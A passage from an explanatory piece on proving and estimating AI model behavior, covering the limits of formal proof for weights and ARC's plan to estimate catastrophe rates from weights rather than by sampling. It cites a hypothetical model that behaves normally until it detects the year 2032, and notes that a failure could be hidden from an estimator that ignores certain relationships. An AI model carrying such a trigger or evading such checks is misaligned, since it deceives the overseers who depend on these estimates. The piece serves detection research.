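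The same approach doesn't extend directly to trained weights, for two reasons. First, "never crashes" is a sensible requirement for almost any program, whatever its purpose, but proving it for the software that runs a language model wouldn't limit what the model could write. Second, a programmer usually has a reason why each piece of code works, and a proof can follow those reasons step by step. Weights come from training instead, and in the small transformers that Gross and colleagues studied, numerical errors cancelled for no reason that anyone could describe.

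Code is also easier to repair than a language model. When Claude found a bug, it could patch the code and then prove the theorem for the patched version. Nobody can yet do this reliably with a language model, where changing some weights to prevent one bad answer may alter many others. Making proofs easier also doesn't help when the statement is false, and the BEAVER results suggest that many of the statements people would like to prove about present models are false.

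AI can help write verifiers. Vibecheck, written largely by Claude, came second in the 2026 competition. AI could also write machine-checked proofs that a verifier is sound or that the deployed program matches the file. These proofs would strengthen guarantees that people already know how to state.

### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, wants to keep some of the advantages of proof without requiring a proof. It aims to estimate from a model's weights how often the model will cause a catastrophe. This frequency is the average of $C(M(x))$ over inputs $x$, where $M$ is the model and $C$ returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 otherwise. Developers would then train the model until the estimate was acceptably low.

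Sampling can estimate this average, but it is nearly useless for very rare events, or for a model that changes its behavior only after a particular signal. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The weights must contain whatever causes this change, so a method that analyzes the weights could in principle detect it in advance.

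The two-neuron network shows how such a method can beat sampling. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ follow independent bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then $z_1$ and $z_2$ also follow bell curves, with standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, and the average of $\max(z, 0)$ for such a curve is $1/\sqrt{\pi}$. The average output is therefore

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.128.$$

Getting within about 0.001 of this by sampling takes some 1.4 million runs.

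In a deeper network, the values no longer follow bell curves after the first ReLU. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) handles this by passing cumulants from layer to layer. Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution, starting with the mean and the variance. In tests on fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and random weights, the best versions of the method estimated the average output more efficiently than sampling. The advantage was greater for rarer events.

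These estimates have no guaranteed margin of error, because the algorithm has to ignore some relationships between neurons. In the $|x|$ network, each of the two hidden neurons is active half the time if the inputs are spread evenly around zero. An estimator that treated the neurons as independent would estimate that they are active together a quarter of the time, but they never are. Unlike a relaxation, which errs only towards caution, an estimate can err in either direction, and someone who knew which relationships the estimator ignored could use them to hide a failure. ARC therefore wants an estimator that works even on weights chosen to make it fail, but nobody has built one.

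ARC's research now aims at what it calls the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that an algorithm that uses a network's structure can estimate any quantity at least as well as random sampling can. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes the change of direction in 2025 as a move to a more concrete goal and reports the fastest theoretical progress in years. ARC has since launched a public contest with the platform AIcrowd to improve its algorithms for random networks. Its returning executive director calls the agenda an "ambitious bet".

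Random networks are the easy case because they have no structure learned in training. For a trained network, the algorithm also needs an explanation of that structure, written in a formal language. *Competing with sampling* allows the explanation to be as large as the network and just as unreadable to people, because an algorithm would use it. According to a reply to the critique *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a network with a trillion parameters might need an explanation with about a trillion parameters. How to find such an explanation is an open problem.

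Evidence from trained models is less encouraging so far. In the experiments Hilton described, on transformers with one to four layers, methods that analyze the weights estimated the probability of rare outputs better than plain sampling did. But importance sampling, which only runs the model, did best. It chooses inputs likely to produce the rare output, then corrects the estimate for that choice.

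ARC's plan also needs the function $C$, which may be slow or even impractical to compute but must be mathematically well defined. Somebody would therefore have to write down what counts as a catastrophe.
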